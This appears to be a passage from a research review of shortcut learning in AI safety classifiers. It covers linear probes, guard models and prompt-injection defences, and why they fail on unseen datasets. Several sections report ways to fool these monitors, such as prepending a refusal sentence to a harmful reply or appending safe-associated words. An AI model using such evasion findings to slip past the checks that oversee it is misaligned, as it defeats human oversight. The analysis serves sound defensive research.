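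Later work has found gaps of similar size. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, used 29 datasets with 168,440 samples and tested five probe designs, some combining activations from the whole prompt. A simple linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation, but with datasets left out, AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. Most of the variation came from which dataset the team left out. Fomin worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. *False Sense of Security* (2025), from another team, also reports probes that fail on unseen malicious datasets.

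Some developers now use the test as a routine check. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, ran it on their own detector with 16 public benchmarks. The detector scored far below its average on one of them, ilion-bench, which they attribute to that benchmark's role-playing format. They also group near-identical prompts and keep each group entirely in either the training or the test data. This prevents a detector from scoring well by remembering a prompt's wording, but each source can still appear in both training and testing, so other cues to the source can still help the detector.

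### Recognising the source of a prompt

A probe can only use a prompt's source as a shortcut if the activations contain information about it. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, and 96.6% using a different set of features described below.

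Some of the clues came from how Fomin assembled the prompts. Every Mosscap prompt came with the same system message, which gave the model a secret password. Every LLMail prompt had the form "Subject: … Body: …", and InjecAgent prompts included descriptions of software tools. Differences in topic would also help, since a classifier can tell a business email from a jailbreak without relying on artefacts of data collection.

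To see whether the safety probe used this information, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so if the probe's weights pointed in a random direction, about 0.4% (16/4,096) of their magnitude would lie along those 16 directions. The actual share was 9.2%.

The overlap is much larger than chance, but some of it is unavoidable. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a direction that separates the two also helps to distinguish the datasets. We would expect this result whether the probe uses source cues or recognises real signs of an attack.

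### The retention score

Fomin then asked which features depend on a particular dataset. Single activations are hard to interpret, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.

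He trained a probe on these features and recorded the weight it gave to each. He then retrained the probe once for each dataset, leaving that dataset out. The retention score of a feature is the smallest ratio of its new weight to its full weight:

retention = minimum over datasets of (weight with the dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

A score near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A low score means at least one dataset accounts for much of the weight, and a negative ratio means the feature switches from indicating one label to the other.

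Suppose a probe uses datasets A, B and C, and C consists of harmless emails. Positive weights point towards "malicious" and negative weights towards "harmless".

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Email header | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.1 | −0.6 |

For the request to ignore rules, the ratios are 1.8/2.0 = 0.90, 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 and 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, so the retention score is 0.85. For the email header, the ratios are about 0.97, 1.03 and 0.20, so the score is 0.20. The probe associates email headers with harmlessness mainly because of dataset C.

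Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The cutoff is arbitrary and has a large effect on these shares. On Llama, the share was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. The share also depends on how many features he counted. With a cutoff of 0.5, it was 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200.

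Fomin divided the 14 Llama features into two groups. Eight were active about as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they mostly indicated which dataset a prompt came from. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common on malicious prompts, but their weight still depended on a particular dataset. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out of training. Counting how often such a feature occurs with each label would have made it look useful. However, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1.5, 13 features fall into the first group and only one into the second.

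A feature can have a low retention score without being spurious. Mosscap accounted for six of Llama's low scores, more than any other dataset, and it supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects requests for a secret password could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out and still be a good sign of an attack. Because the score uses the minimum ratio, dependence on a single dataset is enough for a feature to count as a shortcut, and adding more datasets can lower the score but never raise it.

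The score can also miss shortcuts. If several attack datasets contain prompts written by the same language model, a feature that detects that model's phrasing may keep its weight whichever dataset Fomin leaves out. He would then count the feature as stable, although it could fail on attacks written by people.

Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features he identified cause the gap. Removing all of them from the Llama probe changed its AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. The later paper *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes this as evidence that such shortcuts do not account for the gap. Fomin's original explanation is more cautious, noting that other features may carry the same information. In that case, removing the 14 would change little even if the probe relied heavily on source cues. His other attempts to close the gap also failed.

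### Other explanations for the gap

Leaving a dataset out of training removes more than its superficial cues. In the example with planted emails, the training data contained no attack hidden inside another text. A classifier that missed those attacks might have relied on the email format, or it might never have learned that an attack can be hidden this way.

To see how much unfamiliar kinds of attack matter, Fomin compared leaving out one dataset at a time with leaving out every dataset in a category. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the whole category was left out, so training on either AdvBench or HarmBench helped the probe with the other. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% for injections hidden in outside material, so training on another dataset in those categories barely helped.

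This counts against the idea that the gap comes mainly from missing categories of attack. The probe even caught about 10 percentage points more of the LLMail attacks when BIPIA and InjecAgent, which contain related attacks, were also left out of training, the opposite of what that idea predicts. But the categories are broad. One of the two jailbreak datasets contains role-play and the other contains multilingual attacks, so leaving out either could still remove techniques that the probe needed to learn.

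A test that leaves out attacks but not harmless sources can give a very different result. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families it had not seen, with no false positives. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector could pass by recognising that pool and flagging everything else. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a harder test set that combines attacks from an outside dataset with harmless prompts from NotInject that contain words common in attacks.

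Label conventions can also lower the score. If 10% of the labels in a left-out dataset follow a different rule from the training data, a classifier that applies the training rule perfectly can score no more than 90%. Goehausen and Sousa search for near-identical prompts with different labels in different datasets, and have people relabel them. This finds direct conflicts, but not borderline prompts that appear in only one dataset. Mo and colleagues' guard models still did much worse on left-out sources after relabelling under one rule, so conventions probably aren't the whole explanation there. Fomin kept the original labels, so his results can't show how much the conventions contributed.

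A badly placed threshold is another possible cause. A probe may score every attack in a new dataset above every harmless prompt but still below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it then misses every attack even though its ranking is perfect. In Fomin's data, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. The accuracy figures all use 0.5, so they combine errors in ranking with errors in the threshold.

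AUC needs no threshold, but pooling scores from different classifiers can cause a similar problem. Each left-out dataset has its own probe. Suppose one probe gives an attack 0.4 and a harmless prompt 0.1, while another gives an attack 0.9 and a harmless prompt 0.5. Each ranks its own pair correctly. When we pool the four scores, the first attack falls below the second harmless prompt, so one of the four attack-harmless pairs is ranked wrongly and the AUC is 0.75. Such differences in scale could explain some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912, but not all of it, because the AUC within BIPIA alone was only 0.655.

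David and Fomin avoid the fixed threshold by ranking each dataset's attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama, this gave an AUC of about 0.81 for HarmBench, much better than the 43% detection rate in the earlier paper would suggest. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a poor threshold caused many of the misses on HarmBench.

Moving the threshold doesn't always help. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released detectors on one dataset and kept it fixed in five test conditions. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of about 1% or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful requests with legitimate requests about the same material. It reports cases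 where a probe was substantially worse at ranking harmful requests above legitimate ones on these pairs, and still made errors after its threshold was recalibrated.

The gap also depends on how the probe's activations are obtained. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input. They trained and tested the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama, this raised the average AUC for left-out datasets by 3.8 points. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of either label, raised it by 3.6 points, while an irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference. The training datasets stayed the same, so their contents alone don't determine how well a probe transfers.

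*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that the training data of PIGuard, a released prompt-attack detector, included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of cases with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of cases with a new one. Training on an instruction gave no visible advantage when the instruction appeared in a different form. However, only nine instructions were new to PIGuard, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

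## Experiments that change the wording of a prompt

When a classifier fails on a dataset left out of its training, many differences between the training data and the new data could be responsible. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing only part of a prompt's wording. In the cleanest version, a paired edit, they change one cue in a text without changing its correct label, then compare the classifier's decisions on the two versions. If they also know the training data, they can often work out where the classifier learned the cue. Few experiments on safety classifiers are quite this clean, because an edit usually changes more than one thing.

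### Harmless requests written like harmful ones

*False Sense of Security*, by Cheng Wang and colleagues, examines activation probes. The team combined a harmful dataset with a harmless one, using at most 500 prompts from each, and ran the prompts through seven language models. For each model, they held out 20% of the prompts for testing and trained a probe on the last-token activations of the rest. The probes classified the held-out prompts with above 98% accuracy for every model.

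The probes did much worse on new harmful datasets. For this test, they were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also labelled 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another instruction dataset, as harmless, so they were labelling most unfamiliar prompts harmless regardless of content. This may be because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of direct instructions. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do well in training and miss nearly all of AdvBench.

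The team tested whether surface patterns alone could separate the datasets. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and phrases of up to three words appear with each label. On the same data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the language model has barely begun to process the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate. These results show that a classifier could separate the datasets using very simple cues, but not that the original probes did so.

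To test this more directly, the team asked GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset.

| Language model | Harmful dataset | Ordinary test prompts | Harmless rewrites in the same form | Rewrites after paraphrasing |
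|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The correct label for every rewrite is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe flagged 75.6% of them. With two more harmful datasets included, accuracy on the rewrites ranged from 8.0% to 36.5% for probes trained with Alpaca and from 13.5% to 37.0% for those trained with Dolly. (One passage in the paper predicts that a classifier sensitive to harm would do worse on the rewrites, which would be true only if their correct label were still "harmful". The paraphrasing results make little sense on that reading.)

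The false alarms are good evidence that the probes responded to something other than harm. Sentence form is the most likely candidate, but the team also told GPT-4o to choose substitutes that looked or sounded like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some rewrites may therefore have used vocabulary close to that of the harmful prompts, or read oddly enough to confuse a probe.

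The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because these probes tended to label unfamiliar prompts harmless, which alone would produce high accuracy on a set of harmless paraphrases. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would provide a useful comparison. If the probes labelled those harmless too, they would be treating any new phrasing as harmless.

The team also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts by Paul Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, often because they contain an alarming word, and 200 harmful prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", where a "strangle" is a trading strategy. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

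The researchers attribute these errors to trigger words. But most of the harmless XSTest prompts are also questions, so a probe trained on harmful questions might flag them because they are questions. A paired edit could distinguish between the two explanations, for example by replacing "strangle" with "choose" and checking whether the probe still flags the question.

### What a failed probe shows about the language model

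These failures could mean that a language model's activations contain no general representation of harm, or that they contain one and the probes didn't use it. *False Sense of Security* supports the second explanation. It asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. However, the prompts came from the original datasets, which a model might also be able to sort by wording.

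A small example shows how a probe can fail even when the activations represent harm perfectly. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers, one for sentence form and one for harm. Every harmful training prompt has the value 1 for both, and every harmless one has 0 for both. A probe might compute

score = 3 × form + 1 × harm − 2

and flag any prompt with a score above zero. Harmful training prompts score 2 and harmless ones score −2, so the probe makes no mistakes in training. A harmless rewrite in the same form has the values 1 and 0. It scores 1, and the probe flags it.

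The second number, the one for harm, would have identified every rewrite correctly, but the probe could fit the training data without it. If the developer added the rewrites to the training data with the label "harmless", sentence form would no longer be enough to predict the labels, and the probe would have to use the number for harm. The failure therefore shows a problem with the dataset and the probe, but it doesn't establish what the model represents.

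*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that all the AdvBench prompts in its data ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended with any punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99.

He removed the final punctuation from each prompt and used 100 prompts from each dataset to fit a direction (a set of weights, like those of a linear probe) in each of 12 small language models. The directions also worked on datasets he had not used for fitting. They ranked HarmBench requests above Alpaca prompts with an average AUC of 0.961, and above the harmless XSTest prompts with an average AUC of 0.979.

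This result is compatible with the near-zero detection rates in *False Sense of Security*, though the two look very different. AUC measures ranking, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold. The training data also differed. Llorente-Saguer fitted his directions on harmful and harmless instructions, so a contrast between questions and instructions was less available as a cue.

Removing the full stop eliminated one cue, but sentence form could still have helped separate harmful from harmless prompts in his tests on XSTest, because its harmless prompts are questions and AdvBench consists of instructions. The average AUC for AdvBench was slightly higher against XSTest (0.998) than against Alpaca (0.992), although the XSTest prompts are meant to be harder.

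*False Sense of Security* also includes plots in which harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fall in the same clusters. The plots use principal component analysis, which shows the directions along which the activations vary most, so a difference in harm that lies along another direction may not be visible. Llorente-Saguer found that his harm directions were on average 82° from the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, where 90° would mean no overlap.

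### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues looked for a representation of harm in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by changing the models' activations and observing their answers. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

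The analysis focused on prompts that a model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted were mostly closer to those for other harmful prompts, and the activations for harmless prompts that it refused were closer to those for other harmless prompts. At the end of the input, the activations clustered by whether the model had refused the prompt.

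The team then calculated two directions:

- The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless prompts, at the end of the instruction.
- The refusal direction is the average for refused prompts minus the average for accepted prompts, at the end of the input.

Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. To distinguish the two directions, the team needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

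For a harmless instruction, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether it refuses.

The wording of the prompts could also have influenced these directions. The harmful prompts came mostly from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest, so the harmfulness direction may partly encode sentence form. But a direction that encoded only sentence form would be unlikely to change the answer to a question about harm, so the experiment is better evidence that the model represents harm than a probe's accuracy on the same datasets would be.

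Llorente-Saguer's results fit with this separation. His directions detected harmful prompts almost equally well in models that other developers had altered to stop refusing, with AUCs within 0.003 of those for the unaltered versions. He also found that two ways of reading the activations gave directions about 73° apart, each of which detected harm well. This is a reason to be careful about calling any one direction the model's only representation of harm.

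Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. It correctly classified as harmless 78.5% to 100% of the XSTest prompts that the three chat models had wrongly refused, while the probes in *False Sense of Security* correctly classified 20% to 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The training data may explain much of the difference, because Latent Guard's harmless examples came from a pool that included other XSTest prompts. The detectors also use activations from different layers. Zhao and colleagues warn that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike its training data.

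### Deleting words and reversed rankings

Another way to test for a cue is to delete it. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that, across several language models, the AUC of linear probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. They conclude that the probes were acting as keyword counters.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. At 0.10, the harmless prompt scores higher in about 90% of pairs, and flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUC to 0.90. Llorente-Saguer makes this correction for his untrained baselines and reports the larger of the two values, so readers need to know which convention a paper follows.

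A probe that only counted the deleted words would give every prompt the same score after the deletion, so its AUC would be 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 shows that something else in the prompts still affects the scores. Suppose a probe adds 5 points for the word "hack", which appears in every harmful prompt, and 1 point for "please", which appears in every harmless one. The probe ranks the training prompts correctly because 5 is more than 1. After "hack" is deleted, harmful prompts score 0 and harmless ones score 1, so the AUC falls from 1 to 0. Deleting words could also reverse the ranking if it leaves harmful prompts short or ungrammatical and the probe treats such text as harmless.

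Deletion can also remove real evidence of harm, such as the word "kill" in "How do I kill my neighbour?", and even a perfect classifier might label what is left as safe. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes a similar effect for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in language models. Their AUC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as some system prompts. That text may have been valid evidence, so such a drop doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut.

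Matched pairs avoid this problem. *The Illusion of Intent* also tests probes on harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports further weaknesses. The researchers then trained probes on such pairs, a method they call Contrastive Intent Probing. In a pilot study, these probes handled same-vocabulary pairs substantially better than probes trained in the standard way. If that result holds on pairs from new sources, it would indicate that activations contain information about intent that standard training does not use.

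Accuracy at ranking matched pairs can overstate how well a probe would work as a deployed filter. *The Entanglement Wall*, which uses 450 manually reviewed pairs, points out that harmful requests can score higher than their harmless partners while the scores still overlap across pairs. A filter scores one prompt at a time against a single threshold, so a probe that ranks every pair correctly can still misclassify prompts.

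### Keywords in guard models

Guard models have far more capacity than linear probes, and developers usually train them on larger and more varied data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested whether they still depend on individual words. They ranked the words in the training data of two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard, by local mutual information, the frequency-weighted version of PMI:

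LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

In WildGuard's data, the five tokens most strongly associated with the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts were often questions, while harmful ones were often commands beginning with words like "write", "generate" or "create". The weighting also favours common words, so "the" and "of" were associated with harmful prompts.

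The team took the 100 words most associated with each label and ran two experiments. In the first, they made prompts by randomly stringing together 1 to 100 of the words associated with the harmful label. Both guards generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words increased, compared with prompts made from random vocabulary. This shows that the words can trigger a guard without a coherent request. It is weaker evidence that the guards are making a mistake, because it isn't clear how a guard should label a string of words such as "controversial target from against". Some of the words may also suggest conflict or harm in a way that random vocabulary doesn't.

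The other experiment is closer to a paired edit. The team appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring wrongful refusals. The added words formed strings like "? I What How can game As", which don't make a harmful request harmless. With enough added words, NemoGuard missed up to 135 prompts (20%), compared with about 40 (6%) of the originals. WildGuard missed up to 20 (3%), compared with about 5 (1%). The counts for the original prompts are inferred from each guard's recall.

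Tasawong and colleagues then compared the share of these keywords in several benchmarks with their share in WildGuard's training data. The table shows part of the comparison.

| Prompts | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data, harmless | 33.0% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard training data, harmful | 9.6% | 34.4% |
| OR-Bench, harmless | 14.6% | 29.8% |
| OR-Bench, harmful | 18.4% | 28.3% |
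| XSTest, harmless | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 36.2% | 13.5% |

The mix of words in OR-Bench's harmless prompts is closer to that of WildGuard's harmful training prompts than to that of its harmless ones, and WildGuard flagged so many of them that its precision was 39.9%. On XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble the harmless training data, its precision was 98.4%. The researchers interpret this as evidence of keyword bias. However, they used only the hard subset of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, which could be difficult for reasons other than their keywords.

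WildGuard's results on XSTest are a problem for the keyword explanation. The 200 harmful prompts contain even more safe-associated words than the 250 harmless ones, so a guard that mainly counted keywords would miss most of them. WildGuard caught 183 (91.5%). Its precision implies that it wrongly flagged only about 3 of the harmless prompts, far fewer than the probes in *False Sense of Security* did. WildGuard's training data includes harmless prompts written to look unsafe, which may have taught it to use more than the alarming words.

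Together, the results suggest that keywords influence WildGuard's decisions without determining them. The team found the same when they tried to subtract this influence. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning and leave only the effect of the keywords.

| Adjustment to WildGuard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
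|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Full subtraction for harmful-associated words | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Full subtraction for safe-associated words | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

On average over six benchmarks, subtracting the effect of harmful-associated words reduced false alarms, but the guard also missed more harmful prompts. Subtracting the effect of safe-associated words did the opposite. Average F1 never rose above 80.8, even with a partial subtraction. A shuffled prompt still contains any words that are real evidence of harm, so the method removes useful information along with the shortcut.

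### Position, trigger words and topic

Some developers fine-tune the chat model itself to ignore injected instructions, using examples of attacks and harmless inputs. The resulting model can learn cues from its training data just as a classifier can. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They also tested five separate prompt-attack detectors.

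In attack data, the injected instruction usually comes after a legitimate one. The team suspected that defended models had learned to reject whatever comes later in a prompt, so they put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in the same prompt. The table shows how often each model failed to answer questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Model and defence | No answer to the first question | No answer to the second question |
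|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The published prompt template for Llama puts the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate "input" field. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one field and treat the other as data, so the developers may have intended the model to ignore a question in the data field. The Mistral template puts both questions in the same instruction, so the Mistral results are much better evidence of a position cue than the Llama results.

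The team counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be formatting errors or unfinished answers. But a five-question version of the test, run on Mistral with and without StruQ, supports the same conclusion. The response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards with StruQ but stayed stable without it.

To test the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, each containing three words that are common in attacks. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of these, compared with 9.1% of a set of ordinary harmless prompts. The two sets differ in more than their trigger words, so the 49-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of those words. The team's other test is more informative because it removed the trigger words from the same 113 prompts.

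| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by more than half, which is strong evidence that it relied on them. For LakeraGuard the difference was only about 11 points, much less than expected from the gap between the two sets of prompts. Deepset's result changed by the equivalent of one prompt. It flagged most harmless prompts with or without the trigger words, so its over-defence must have other causes.

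When the team asked the fine-tuned chat models to identify attacks, Llama 3 with SecAlign wrongly flagged 15.9% of the NotInject prompts, up from 7.1% for the original model, but Mistral with SecAlign flagged none. Li and colleagues state that inserting neutral technical terms instead of trigger words didn't increase refusals, but they give no figures for this.

The evidence on topic is the weakest of the three. The team argues that defended models do badly on subjects missing from their training data, citing average accuracy on three exam benchmarks, which fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and by between 9 and 13 points for the other three defended models. They didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so fine-tuning may have reduced accuracy on every topic. Three of the four averages for the defended models are also within 0.1 points of those from the test with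 two questions per prompt, which suggests that the researchers reused those results. If so, much of the apparent effect of topic is the failure to answer the second question, which that test had already measured.

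## Two studies that follow a cue from the dataset to the decision

Word counts can show that a dataset contains a cue, and paired edits can show that a classifier responds to it. Tasawong and colleagues did both for individual keywords. Two studies from 2026 do the same for other cues and add control edits, which are unrelated to the cue, to measure how often a guard's verdict changes anyway. Feng and colleagues counted refusals in the training data of several guard models, then added refusal sentences to harmful replies. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) searched for cues in records of AI agents using tools, then changed the cues and had guards judge the records again.

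### Refusals in the training data

When a chatbot declines a harmful request, the prompt is harmful but the reply is harmless. The training data for a guard that checks replies therefore contains many refusals labelled "harmless". Feng and colleagues counted these labels in the WildGuardMix dataset and in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guards. They included only replies to harmful prompts.

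| Type of reply and its label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix have the label "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals (0.6%) have the label "harmful". A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful would correctly label 89% of these replies in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training therefore strongly rewards a guard for recognising refusals, even if it ignores everything else in the reply.

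The two datasets overlap. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025, *GuardReasoner*) built GR-Train from four existing datasets, and 68% of its examples come from the WildGuardMix training set. The 114 exceptions presumably come from the other three. Before counting, Feng and colleagues also discarded GR-Train examples whose written reasoning contradicted the label, which may have removed some harmful refusals.

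They trace the imbalance to taking harmless replies from models with safety training, which usually refuse harmful prompts, and harmful replies from models without it, which usually comply. Neither kind of model is likely to write a reply that declines the request and then fulfils it, so the data lacks such replies.

WildGuardMix fits this account only in part, because Rao and colleagues mostly told the same models either to refuse or to comply. This instruction separated refusals from harmful replies much as using two kinds of model would have. For some prompts that contained several requests, GPT-4 wrote the refusals and other models wrote the harmful replies, because GPT-4 was too likely to refuse.

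The zero in the table may reflect the labelling as well as how the models wrote. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify conversations. In their published prompt, they ask whether the reply refuses the request and, if it doesn't, whether it is harmful. If they labelled the training replies with the same prompt, a refusal could never be labelled "harmful", whatever else it contained.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

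To test whether guards had learned the association, Feng and colleagues put a sentence declining the request before each of the 282 harmful replies in the WildGuardMix test set. They left the replies themselves unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful".

They tried three refusal sentences, based on the most common refusals in the WildGuardMix training data, and calculated

flip rate = harmful replies flipped by at least one sentence / all harmful replies,

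where a flip means that the guard called the original reply harmful and the edited one harmless. Three attempts give more opportunities for an accidental flip than one. The team therefore repeated the test with three control sentences: one that introduces the requested information, one that mentions safety without declining, and one that states an unrelated fact.

| Guard | Harmful replies caught before the edit | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
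|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
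| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |

The flip rate understates the effect on WildGuard because its denominator includes all harmful replies, even the third that WildGuard had already missed. A refusal sentence flipped about 56% of the replies that WildGuard originally caught.

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Refusal sentences had little more effect on them than the controls did. The difference was about one reply out of 282 for the 8B guard and four for the 4B guard.

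GuardReasoner-8B has a flip rate of 15.96%, but its flip rate with control sentences was 5.67%, so some of its flips may reflect a general sensitivity to added text. The larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard exceed their control rates by only about two points, or six replies, so the evidence for a refusal shortcut is much weaker for them than for WildGuard. Their developers have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders cannot check it for the same imbalance.

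Refusal sentences also flipped classifiers' verdicts when they were added in the middle or at the end of a reply. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, WildGuard's flip rate was 55% with the sentence at the start and 59% with it at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B's flip rate was 39% with the sentence at the end, although it had caught only 49% of the harmful replies before the sentence was added. Feng and colleagues report control rates only for the start of replies in the WildGuardMix test set, so it isn't clear how many of these flips would have happened with any added sentence.

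### Refusal phrases and refusal labels

Feng and colleagues then split the refusal sentences into parts to see what WildGuard was responding to. An apology alone flipped 7% of the harmful replies. An apology followed by an unfinished refusal flipped 16%, and the complete sentence flipped 38%. A fragment that mentioned the request without declining it flipped none. They conclude that the effect grows as the text expresses a refusal more completely, and that accumulating keywords can't explain it.

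Familiar wording could explain part of the same pattern, because each added part brings the text closer to a sentence that is common in the training data. Two other complete refusals with different wording flipped only 15% and 7% of WildGuard's verdicts. If only meaning mattered, we would expect them to work about as well as the others. Wording made less difference to GuardReasoner-8B, whose flip rates were between 9% and 12% for all six refusal sentences tested.

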